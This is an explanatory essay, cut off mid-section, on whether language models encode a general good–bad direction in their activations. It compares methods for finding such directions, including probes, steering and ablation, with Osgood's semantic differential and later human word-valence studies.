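# Do Language Models Have a General Internal Axis for How Good an Outcome Is?

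## What the question asks and how directions inside a model are found

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text, and many properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists directions for gender, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and the Golden Gate Bridge. The hypothesis of a general evaluative axis is that a single direction inside a language model encodes how good something is, across topics, tasks and points of view.

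There are two main reasons to think a language model might have such an axis. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that good versus bad is the strongest dimension in people's ratings of words, and models learn from text that people wrote. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain converts the value of unlike rewards into a common currency, a single internal scale on which it can compare them. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) contrasts this idea with a modular alternative, in which a model has separate machinery for each kind of judgment. A general axis would also be useful, because anyone with access to the model's internal numbers could check what it treats as desirable without relying on what it writes about itself.

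### What "good" could mean

Experiments on this question have measured at least five different things. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) contrasted pleasant with unpleasant words, such as "incredible" and "horrible" in one-line film reviews. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) contrasted texts expressing joy, love, excitement and gratitude with texts expressing sadness, anger, fear and disgust, which is closer to contrasting happy and unhappy events. Lu and colleagues extended the idea to true and false statements, including ones as simple as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet.

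*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studies whether an attempt is going well, defined as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) studies a similar quantity, an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) offers models pairs of tasks and treats the task the model chooses to complete as the better one.

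When a model writes an accurate news report about an earthquake, the words are grim and the event is terrible, but every statement is true and the attempt is going well. The model might or might not have chosen this task over writing a limerick. A direction could track any one of these properties without carrying any information about the others, so an experiment that finds "a good–bad direction" confirms much less than the general hypothesis.

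Gilg and colleagues add a distinction that cuts across all five meanings. An ice cream can be cold, which is a descriptive property, or good, which is an evaluation: how favourable the thing is to the model in its current context. A direction for cheerful vocabulary would be descriptive in this sense, however neatly it sorted good words from bad. (None of these measurements bears on whether a model feels anything.)

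### Activations and layers

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and a stack of layers modifies these lists in turn until the last layer produces the prediction. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. An activation has 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 5,376 in Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. It is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space.

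Experimenters have to choose which tokens and which layer to take activations from. Lu and colleagues used the last token before the answer, because its activation contains the model's final decision. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the text. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues built the same axis at every layer of the model Qwen3-8B, the directions before layer 13 were nearly at right angles to those after it. So directions from different layers can fail to match even if they represent the same property. According to Lee and colleagues, properties are usually easiest to find in the middle layers, but the mathematical arguments for expecting straight-line directions apply to the last layer.

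A model also may not represent a property along a straight line. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is testable only once it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset. This standard is hard to meet for a general axis, because no single combination of these can establish generality. The evidence has to come from consistent results across many combinations.

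### Four ways of finding a direction

The simplest recipe starts with two piles of examples, one good and one bad. Average the activations in each pile and subtract:

v = (mean of the good activations) − (mean of the bad activations)

This method is called the *difference of means*. Jiang and colleagues applied it to 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each try. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule. They then subtracted the average activation over the words before the dash from the average over the words after it, so that the two sets of activations differ mainly in whether the attempt has just succeeded.

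The *first principal component* is the direction along which a model's activations vary most around their average, and computing it requires no labels. Lu and colleagues found their axis this way, using the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the model supported or opposed 134 statements on matters such as abortion. The component accounted for 26.3 percent of the variation. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction is good, so the researcher has to set the sign using labelled examples, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains. The direction of greatest variation also may not be the direction of the concept, as *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out. Lu and colleagues picked statements that split about evenly between support and opposition so that the component would capture the judgment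 rather than the topic.

A *linear probe* is a predictor that learns from labelled activations. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

The list of weights, w, is the direction. Gilg and colleagues fitted their weights to 4,000 tasks, each of which had a utility. They calculated these utilities, which are numbers, from the model's choices between pairs of tasks. Training optimizes only for accurate prediction, so a probe will use anything in the activations that improves its predictions.

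With a *sparse autoencoder* the researcher does not specify a concept in advance. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to break activations into a large dictionary of features and to rebuild each activation from the few features that are active. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of locating concepts, gives the first step as

features = ReLU(L h + b)

where L is a table of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the researcher searches the dictionary for features that respond to good or bad things. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary of 16,384 features for the model Gemma-2-9B. It rebuilt the activations with a normalised error of 0.21, so part of the signal escapes the dictionary altogether.

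### An example in two dimensions

Once there is a direction v, two formulas do most of the work. The projection of an activation h is a single number, how far h lies along v:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares two directions, u and v:

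cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

For example, an invented model has activations with only two entries and reads four sentences, two about good outcomes and two about bad ones. The good activations, (8, 5) and (2, 7), average to (5, 6). The bad ones, (5, 1) and (−1, 3), average to (2, 2). The difference of means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. "The surgery saved her" has activation (8, 5), so its projection is (8 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 8.8. The other three projections are calculated the same way.

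| Sentence | Activation | Projection on difference of means | Projection on first principal component | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgery saved her | (8, 5) | 8.8 | 8 | +1 |
| The concert delighted everyone | (2, 7) | 6.8 | 2 | +1 |
| The surgery killed her | (5, 1) | 3.8 | 5 | −1 |
| The concert bored everyone | (−1, 3) | 1.8 | −1 | −1 |

Any threshold between 3.8 and 6.8 on the difference of means separates good from bad. No threshold on the first principal component does. The four points average to (3.5, 4). Their squared distances from that average sum to 45 horizontally and 20 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variation is horizontal, (1, 0). Both surgery sentences score higher along it than both concert sentences, so the component separates the sentences by topic and places a death above a delightful concert. Yet its cosine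 similarity with the difference of means is 3/5 = 0.6, which would look like respectable agreement in a results table.

A probe fitted to give +1 on the good sentences and −1 on the bad ones matches all four targets exactly, with score = (2x + 6y − 31) / 15, where x and y are the two entries. Its direction is (1, 3), and its cosine with the difference of means is 15 / (5 × √10), about 0.95. The two directions differ slightly because the probe cancels out the topic, which still affects the other projections (8.8 against 6.8 for two equally good outcomes). A sparse autoencoder would need far more than four activations to learn anything.

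Unlike this space, a real model's space has thousands of dimensions, so two random directions are almost always close to right angles. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 5,376 dimensions, their cosine is typically around 0.01. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far larger than expected by chance, though the two directions are still far from identical.

Cosines also depend heavily on preprocessing. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Khan and colleagues found a cosine of 0.076 between a direction for emotional valence and a direction for the sentiment of tweets. The cosine rose to 0.717 after they removed from the valence direction a component that accounted for 99.74 percent of the variation among emotionally neutral texts. When one component is much larger than the others, a slight mismatch in it can outweigh everything else that two directions share. Probes on the emotion scores classified the tweets with about 88 percent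 accuracy both before and after the removal, so the shared information was present even when the cosine was low.

### Steering, ablation, and why decoding is not enough

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h becomes h + a v

In the invented model, adding v once to the activation of "The surgery killed her" gives (5, 1) + (3, 4) = (8, 5), the activation of "The surgery saved her". Moving the same starting activation along the probe's direction until the score reaches +1 gives (6.5, 5.5), which is not the activation of any of the four sentences. So the direction that best measures a quantity may work less well than another for changing it.

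Ablation removes the direction:

h becomes h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Both surgery sentences then have the coordinates (2.72, −2.04), so no later part of the model could distinguish the rescue from the death. In a model with thousands of dimensions, other copies of the information may well survive.

Steering and ablation both need controls, since any large enough disturbance changes a model's output. Khan and colleagues also steered along 50 random directions, and the strongest of these moved the model's sentiment judgments more than their uncleaned valence direction did. When they removed the seven-dimensional space that their emotion directions span, the 0.5B model's accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 percentage points, against 0.78 for random seven-dimensional spaces. But the emotion space held much more of the activations' energy, so removing it was a larger disturbance. With the size of the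 disturbance matched, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than the random control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes steering directions that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular inputs.

Researchers accept these difficulties because a successful probe doesn't establish whether the model uses what the probe has found. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A quantity may be recoverable from an activation even if no later layer uses it. Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked the dictionary's features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer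 was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27 percent of answers, while ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. Some of the gap between 27 and 6 percent follows from the selection, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The 6 percent figure is more informative because it shows that most of the features best aligned with the probe had little effect on the answer.

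*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in an image model that counts objects, where some middle-layer activations influenced the count even though a probe could barely recover the count from them.

### Five tests for a general evaluative axis

In the *transfer test*, researchers fit a direction in one domain and check, without refitting it, whether it still separates good from bad in unrelated domains. High accuracy in the original domain is weak evidence that a direction will transfer. Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction from the activations of Gemma-3-27B, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure. The later probes still predicted the model's preferences among familiar kinds of task almost as well as the original, but their accuracy fell sharply on topics absent from training.

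To pass the *outcome test*, a direction has to respond to what happens and not to the wording. "The scan found no trace of cancer" is good news in alarming words, and a last-minute goal is good for only one of the teams. Researchers can test a direction by varying the outcome while keeping the words nearly fixed, or the other way round. Jiang and colleagues ran a small control of this kind. Projections on their axis were higher when the model answered "yes" than "no" to whether its solution was correct. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the question, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not merely mark the word "yes".

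In the *steering test*, researchers push the model's activations along the direction. This must change the model's evaluations or choices in the expected way, and by more than a push of the same size in a random direction, while the output stays coherent. It should also leave unrelated choices unchanged. When Lu and colleagues steered along their axis, they shifted the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between words like "apple" and "banana".

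A direction passes the *ablation test* if removing it impairs evaluation. Sentiment passes in at least one setting. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating their sentiment direction removed 76 percent of the above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews. Gilg and colleagues found that a direction can strongly influence choices without being necessary for them. Steering along their direction in Gemma-3-27B moved the chance that the model picked a given task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, yet removing the direction left 98 to 99 percent of choices unchanged. Their simplest explanation is that the computation is spread over enough other directions for the model to manage without this one.

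A direction can also pass the transfer test but fail the steering test. On the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the same team's probe predicted utilities slightly better than on Gemma (a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874), but steering shifted choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. That was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and single-direction steering may work poorly on this type of model.

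The last test is the *convergence test*, which requires directions found by different methods to coincide. On one set of film-review adjectives in GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.991 between the difference of means and a probe, and 0.946 between the difference of means and the first principal component. For a general axis, directions found from different kinds of good should also coincide, which is much harder to achieve. The directions have to be compared at the same layer, and by their cosine as well as the scores they give to texts, because those scores can correlate even when the directions are far apart. A failure is hard to interpret. Braun found that different styles of prompt gave clearly different steering directions for the same behaviour, and that these worked about equally well. Perfect agreement is also not a sensible target. When Gilg and colleagues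 left one of their five sources of tasks out of the training data and refitted the probe, the new direction's cosine with the old one fell as low as 0.705.

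## The good-bad dimension in human ratings of words

In the early 1950s the American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted to measure connotation, the feel a word has beyond its dictionary definition. Most people feel warmly about "kitten" but not "housefly", though both name small animals. Osgood and George Suci introduced a method for measuring connotation, the semantic differential, in 1952, and published their main results with Percy Tannenbaum in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). People rated many different words on many different scales, and most of what the scales had in common was a good-bad dimension, which Osgood named evaluation.

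### How the semantic differential works

A rater gets a page with a concept at the top, such as TREE, and a list of scales below it. Each scale has seven positions between two opposite adjectives (good–bad, happy–sad, large–small). The middle position means that both adjectives fit equally well, and the three positions on either side mean that the nearer adjective fits slightly, quite closely or extremely closely. People rate ten to twenty scales a minute, even when the adjectives don't literally apply, as with a happy or sad tree. Their ratings are also fairly consistent. *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity* (Darnell, 1964) cites correlations of 0.85 between ratings and an immediate repeat, and 0.66 when the repeat came four weeks later.

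The positions become numbers from 1 to 7, which gives a three-dimensional block of data with raters, concepts and scales as its dimensions. Davis and O'Neill (1977), in *An Irish Personality Differential*, had 111 Dubliners rate 35 kinds of person, such as "A Priest" and "A Poor Person", on 67 scales, for a total of 260,295 ratings. Researchers then flatten the block into a table, often by averaging over the raters, which leaves one row for each concept and one column for each scale.

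The next step is to correlate every pair of columns. If the concepts that people rate as good also tend to be rated as pleasant and clean, those three scales correlate. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for these correlations. It is closely related to finding the first principal component, but the data are ratings instead of activations. Each scale has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the scale follows that factor. Researchers then name each factor themselves, based on the scales with the highest loadings.

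### Evaluation, potency and activity

Osgood's group repeatedly found the same three factors. Good–bad has the highest loading on evaluation, strong–weak on potency and active–passive on activity. The three factors are roughly independent across a varied set of concepts. In Darnell's examples, a kitten is good, weak and active, while quicksand is bad, strong and passive.

*Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the founding studies, in which 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. *A Factor Analytic Study of Semantic Structures* (Wozniak, 1963) reports that evaluation accounted for 70 percent of the common variance in the first two studies in the 1957 book. Common variance is the variation in ratings that the scales share, and the rest is specific to single scales or is noise. According to *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the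 Semantic Differential*, evaluation, potency and activity together usually capture about half of the total variance, with the last two about equal. Together, these figures imply that evaluation, by far the largest factor, accounts for roughly a third of the total variance (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), and the other two for seven or eight percent each.

The researchers chose the scales, and a list full of near-synonyms for "good" would make evaluation the largest factor whatever the raters thought. The third study in the book partly addressed this problem. Osgood's group drew 289 adjective pairs from *Roget's Thesaurus*, kept 76 of them, and collected ratings from another 100 students. The analysis produced eight factors, and evaluation, potency and activity again accounted for most of the variance. But even a fair sample of English adjectives will contain many words of praise and blame, so the size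 of the evaluation factor partly reflects English vocabulary.

Osgood, William May and Murray Miron extended the research beyond English in *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975), which covers some 30 language communities. Translating English scales would have imported English assumptions, so the programme also built scales from each community's own adjectives. Davis and O'Neill used a similar procedure in Dublin. They asked local judges for adjectives to describe "My Mother" or "A Priest", kept a set of frequent but diverse ones, and collected an opposite for each. The concepts in the wider programme ranged from the moon and rivers to education and peace, and the three factors appeared repeatedly across communities.

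In 1958, Hideya Kumata tried to separate the effects of language from those of culture. According to Wozniak's summary, he tested bilingual Japanese and Korean students in the United States alongside Americans who spoke only English. The language of the test made no difference to the factors. Evaluation was the first factor in every group, but potency and activity merged into a single factor that Kumata called dynamism, so evaluation seems to be the most stable of the three.

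Agreement across languages makes it unlikely that the evaluation factor is a quirk of English. It is weaker evidence against a quirk of the method, because every community used the same method. For example, peace has no temperature or hardness, so raters who must call it hot or cold, or hard or soft, can only answer by metaphor. They could easily fall back on their overall feeling about peace, which would affect all such scales at once. This would enlarge any factors the scales share, especially evaluation.

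### From evaluation to valence

In the 1970s the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell recast the three dimensions as features of emotion. Evaluation became pleasure (later renamed valence), activity became arousal, and potency became dominance. The question put to raters also changed. The instructions for ANEW, a widely used list of rated English words, described the top of the valence scale as feeling happy, pleased, satisfied, contented and hopeful. Raters were therefore reporting their own feelings rather than judging whether the thing was good, and the two can differ, as with a vaccination, which is good but unpleasant. Dodds and colleagues complain that researchers have since treated the two sets of dimensions as the same.

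ANEW had just over a thousand words. Researchers later collected ratings online, and the lists grew quickly. First came labMT, which measured only happiness, then a list by Amy Warriner and colleagues, and then Saif Mohammad's NRC VAD lexicon, named after valence, arousal and dominance.

| Word list | Date | Size | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEW | late 1990s | 1,034 words | Valence, arousal, dominance |
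| labMT | around 2010 | over 10,000 words, later extended to ten languages | Happiness |
| Warriner and colleagues | 2013 | nearly 14,000 words | Valence, arousal, dominance |
| NRC VAD | 2018 | over 20,000 words and phrases | Valence, arousal, dominance |

Mohammad replaced the rating scale with best-worst scaling. Raters see four terms at a time and pick the highest and lowest on a given dimension, and these choices determine each term's score, from 0 to 1. This method gives more consistent scores. Researchers check consistency by splitting the raters into two halves and correlating the average scores from each half. For dominance in the list by Warriner and colleagues, this correlation was only 0.77. Dodds and colleagues used the 2018 version of Mohammad's NRC lexicon because the later, expanded version mixes scores from best-worst choices with scores from ordinary rating scales.

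In the large lists, the three dimensions are no longer independent. Valence and dominance correlate at 0.72 in the list by Warriner and colleagues and at 0.49 in the NRC lexicon, so words for good things also tend to be words for powerful things. Mohammad suspected that the raters in the earlier study had not fully understood the difference between valence and dominance. Dodds and colleagues think the correlation is real. The drop from 0.72 to 0.49 suggests that the rating method matters a good deal, but a few confused raters could not explain a correlation as large as 0.49.

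### Scales that change meaning

A scale can mean different things for different concepts, which Osgood's group called *concept-scale interaction*. Darnell gives an invented example in which a large profit is good and a large loss is bad. Ratings on large–small and good–bad could correlate at +1 for PROFIT and −1 for LOSS, but the correlation would be 0 when the two sets of ratings are pooled. An analyst with only the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that size has nothing to do with value for either concept.

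Darnell then tested how widespread the problem is. He asked people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of each of 20 concepts on 75 scales. If a scale has nothing to do with value for a concept, raters shouldn't agree on which end belongs to the best example. They did agree, for at least some concepts, on 72 of the 75 scales, including 44 of the 46 that earlier factor analyses had classed as non-evaluative. Some of this agreement is probably due to chance, since each scale was tested on 20 concepts. But people also ranked the scales by their importance for judging six of the concepts, and the scales they ranked highly tended to be the ones that separated best from worst most reliably, which chance would not produce. So almost any property can be a reason to call something good, depending on what is being judged.

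The number of factors also depends on the concepts being rated. When Osgood, Ware and Morris asked American students in 1961 to rate statements about ways of living, evaluation, potency, activity and a fourth factor merged into one, which the researchers named successfulness. *Passive victim* (2017) also reports a single factor in ratings of labels for women who were raped. The ratings used fifteen adjective pairs, and the factor explained 46.1 percent of the variance in English and 44.5 percent in German. Wozniak describes a study of paintings in which evaluation accounted for 79 percent of the variance in artists' ratings of abstract works, while non-artists' ratings were more or less random.

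In other studies, evaluation splits into several factors. Mayerberg and Bean (1978), in *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, asked 311 graduate students to rate six mathematical concepts, such as algebra and statistics, on 14 scales that were all supposed to measure evaluation. Clear, lucid and intelligible formed one factor, simple and easy another, and valuable, meaningful, important and useful a third. Good–bad formed a factor of its own. In Dublin, Davis and O'Neill separately analysed 33 scales that loaded highly on evaluation and found five factors. They also point out that people can judge someone good and moral without much liking them.

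These results conflict less than they seem to, because factor analysis can only find dimensions along which the data vary. Osgood's group chose concepts to be as diverse as possible, and balanced good ones with bad and strong ones with weak. This helps to make strength independent of goodness, whereas the two would be correlated if the concepts were all athletes. Mayerberg and Bean took six concepts from one subject and kept the differences between individual raters, so their results mostly reflect how students disagree about mathematics. Those results are compatible with a large evaluation factor across concepts as different as kittens, quicksand and peace, but they count against the idea that "good" is a single property that all evaluative words measure equally well.

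Which qualities count as good also depends on who is rating. In another study that Wozniak describes, Navy sonar operators rated sonar sounds. Their ratings produced an evaluation factor whose favourable end included "wide", "deep" and "rumbling".

### What one number leaves out

A word's position on three dimensions does very little to identify it. Osgood's group found that they could not identify a concept from its profile of ratings. In the NRC lexicon, "encrypt" and "albatross" are both neutral in valence and dominance, though their meanings are unrelated. "Albatross" is also neutral only without context. It is a bad omen for sailors and a very rare success for golfers, and raters who see only the word cannot tell which is meant.

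Using a single scale from bad to good also assumes that the better something is, the less bad it is, which psychologists have debated for decades. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed in the 1990s that people evaluate good and bad separately, so that both can be high at once. Russell has defended a single scale for pleasant and unpleasant feeling. The semantic differential can't resolve this because it allows only one mark per scale. Someone who finds a risky operation both very good and very bad will probably mark the middle, and so will someone with no opinion about a brick. Wozniak treats the middle position both as a "neither" answer and as the sign of the greatest conflict. Osgood's group admitted that they had not managed to show that their adjective pairs were true psychological opposites.

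Asking people separately how good and how bad something is avoids forcing both judgments onto one scale, but the answers are hard to interpret. If there is only one underlying scale, the two sets of answers should have a strong negative correlation. Random error pulls any correlation towards zero, so it alone can make one scale look like two.

Directions in a language model have the same ambiguity. If a model had separate directions for good and bad, the difference of means between good texts and bad texts would still give a single direction, the good one minus the bad one. A text high on both would project to the same place as a text low on both.

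### Power and danger as rivals

Dodds and colleagues accept that a few dimensions capture the essential meaning of words but argue that psychologists have settled on the wrong ones. In their account the basic dimensions are power, danger and structure. Their argument starts from the 2018 NRC lexicon, with valence (V), arousal (A) and dominance (D) scores for 20,006 terms. Because the three scores correlate, Dodds and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which is close to principal component analysis, to find three uncorrelated dimensions:

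goodness = 0.86 V − 0.15 A + 0.48 D

aggression = −0.16 V + 0.83 A + 0.54 D

structure = 0.48 V + 0.55 A − 0.69 D

Goodness takes 55.6 percent of the variance, aggression 35.3 and structure 9.1. (High scores on structure mean a lack of it: "confetti" and "popcorn" are at one end and "protocol" and "corporation" at the other.) Dodds and colleagues then turned the plane of goodness and aggression by 45 degrees:

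power = (goodness + aggression) / √2

danger = (aggression − goodness) / √2

Power runs from "void" and "empty" to "success" and "almighty", and danger from "serenity" and "tranquil" to "earthquake" and "toxic".

Dodds and colleagues give two reasons for turning the axes. First, the words with the most extreme scores lie close to the new axes. Of the top 20, 12 line up with power and 8 with danger. The second reason, more important to their argument, is how words are used in real text. They weighted each word by how often it occurs in seven collections: English fiction, Jane Austen's novels, the Sherlock Holmes stories, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, American talk radio and Twitter. In every collection, usage was heavily biased towards safe words, with no comparable bias along the power axis. On the original axes this looks like two separate biases, towards good words and towards gentle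 ones, but on the new axes it is a single bias towards safety. They take this as evidence that power and danger are the more fundamental pair.

A defender of evaluation can reply that rotating the axes doesn't change where the words lie relative to one another. "Success" scores 0.76 on power and −0.05 on danger, and "murderer" scores 0.08 and 0.68. Rotating the axes back by 45 degrees gives "success" a goodness of 0.57 and an aggression of 0.50, and "murderer" −0.42 and 0.54. So the two words are about equally aggressive and differ almost entirely in goodness. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on what a basic dimension is supposed to do.

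If the main axis is supposed to capture the largest differences between words, goodness is the better choice. Rotating the axes to power and danger also makes them correlated, at −0.22, while goodness and aggression are uncorrelated. That figure follows from the variances of aggression (35.3) and goodness (55.6), since (35.3 − 55.6) / (35.3 + 55.6) = −0.22. The correlation would be zero if the two varied equally, and it is negative because goodness varies more. The bias towards safety describes which words people use most, so it doesn't bear on how words differ from one another, which is what evaluation was meant to describe.

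The data also can't show what the basic dimensions of meaning are. Mohammad's raters answered questions about valence, arousal and dominance, so any analysis can only recombine those three. Osgood's group started from 50 or more scales and derived the factors from the ratings. Dodds and colleagues criticise later studies for skipping that step, but their evidence comes from one of those studies. Their results broadly agree with a circle of 28 emotion terms that Russell published in 1980, but Russell's axes were pleasure and arousal, which correspond to goodness and aggression, not to power and danger.

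Part of the challenge still holds, because human ratings of how "good" a word is don't measure goodness alone. The goodness axis includes a substantial amount of dominance, so words that suggest power score higher and words that suggest weakness score lower. "Pajama" is pleasant but submissive, so it scores lower than "triumphant". Goodness and safety are also only 45 degrees apart (cosine 0.71), so a measure of safety alone would separate most good words from most bad ones.

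### Expectations for a system trained on human text

People write differently about things they like and things they dread, so a language model trained to predict their writing should carry information about the good–bad dimension of words. The breadth of the rating studies suggests that this should hold across topics and languages. This is the most secure prediction, but because raters judged isolated words, their ratings give little reason to expect a direction that represents "no trace of cancer" as good news.

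How prominent the good-bad dimension looks should depend on the examples. The first principal component of a model's activations for very diverse words has a fair chance of being evaluative. For a narrow set, the component could combine goodness with strength and activity, as happened with the ways of living, or reflect the difference between clear and useful, as happened with mathematics. A direction fitted in one domain may therefore fail in another, even if the model handles value well in both. For example, a larger profit is better but a larger loss is worse, so a direction fitted to profits that tracked size would rank losses backwards.

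On the rival account, a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words could be tracking safety, or a mixture of pleasantness and power, and ordinary sentiment tests would barely distinguish these possibilities. Words such as "pajama", which are pleasant but weak, are more informative than words such as "triumphant", which score highly on everything. The average projection may also be a poor zero point, because safe words dominate ordinary text, so text with an average projection may be mildly pleasant rather than neutral.

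None of this implies that a single mechanism evaluates things, in people or in models. Osgood, Ware and Morris found that replacing individual ratings with averages left the pattern of factors unchanged, which means that the pattern mainly reflects how concepts differ from each other. It need not describe a process in anyone's head. Correlated but separate judgments are enough to produce a strong factor. If k scales all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component takes this share of the variance:

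(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

If 15 scales correlate with one another at about 0.42, a single factor accounts for 46 percent of the variance, the same share as for the English labels in *Passive victim*. Fifteen separate mechanisms, one for whether a thing is clean, another for whether it is kind, and so on, would produce that figure if the qualities tended to occur together, with clean things somewhat more likely to be kind. A model with 15 separate directions could therefore show the same strong first component, and steering along one of them might not change the other 14 judgments.

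## Good and bad in a model's handling of words and tone

Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table that holds one list of numbers for every token. The list for "winter" is the same in a weather report and a love poem. An embedding is like a person's rating of an isolated word in that it doesn't depend on context, so comparing the two is the simplest way to check whether models learn the good–bad dimension from human text.

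### Words without context

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared human ratings of 301 words with the words' embeddings in three Gemma-3 models, using 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with about 24 raters for each word on each scale. To build a direction for each scale in a model's embedding matrix, they took ten pairs of opposites (good–bad, great–awful and so on), subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. A word's score on a scale is the cosine between its embedding and the scale's direction.

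The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between scales matched the human ones more closely. In the survey, for example, the soft and kind scales correlate because people tend to call soft things kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of scales, once from the survey and once from the 12-billion-parameter model's scores, and the two sets correlated at 0.82. The angles between the directions, which don't depend on which words are in the survey, also followed the human pattern (0.76).

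The first three principal components of the 28 scores accounted for 40 to 55 percent of their variance, compared with about 11 percent if the scales were unrelated. Bad–good had the highest loading on the first component in all three models. It was also one of the two leading scales in the survey, where the first component ran from "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace". As in Osgood's studies, the choice of scales helps explain this. The researchers dropped some near-duplicate scales but kept kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly, sick–healthy and foolish–wise, which also contrast something good with something bad.

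The models' second component fits Osgood's scheme poorly. In the survey, this component was recognisably potency, running from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army". In the models, its leading scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and the words ran from "plain" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming". Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy. The third component roughly matched activity. Evaluation is therefore the part of the human structure that the models reproduce best, and it was also the most consistent factor across Kumata's groups of students.

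GloVe, an older kind of embedding, gives a similar ranking. It learns one list of numbers per word from how often words occur near each other on the web. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, fitted GloVe directions to the word ratings that Warriner and colleagues collected. The fit was best for valence (a correlation of 0.73), followed by dominance (0.67) and arousal (0.58). Plisiecki then placed 27 emotions along these directions, and their valence and dominance positions correlated at 0.96, compared with 0.72 in the human ratings of words. The worry that a "goodness" direction might really measure power is therefore, if anything, more serious for embeddings than for people.

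### What happens when a word moves

Kozlowski and colleagues edited words' embeddings to test whether the overlap between scales affects the rest of the model. They moved a word's embedding along one scale by 35 percent of its length, restored the original length, and then asked the model about the word on a different scale. After they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel".

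They repeated this for every pair of scales, and the size of the side effect rose in line with the cosine between the two directions. Geometry predicts this much for the embeddings. A push of relative length 0.35 along direction u moves a word along another direction w by

0.35 × cos(u, w)

which is about 0.1 for a cosine of 0.3 and 0.02 for a cosine of 0.05. The experiment adds that the shift survives the whole stack of layers and reaches the answer. In the smallest model, the side effects for the most closely aligned scales averaged about 10 percentage points. They were smaller in the two larger models.

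Side effects of this kind make the steering test harder to interpret, because the test requires unrelated choices to stay the same. Beauty and kindness are different properties, but the model represents them as partly related. The cosines between related scales were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, far above chance but far below the value near 1 that a single shared axis would produce.

One way to try to remove the overlap is whitening, a transformation that makes the dimensions of the space uncorrelated. Earlier researchers used it to reduce side effects. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent, so the overlap seems to carry part of what the words mean.

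### The sentiment neuron

Sentiment is harder to judge in running text than in single words, because a review can praise the acting and condemn the film. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI found a surprisingly simple representation of sentiment in a network they had trained for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network, which predates today's standard design, read one character at a time and summarised everything so far in 4,096 numbers, or units. Its training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

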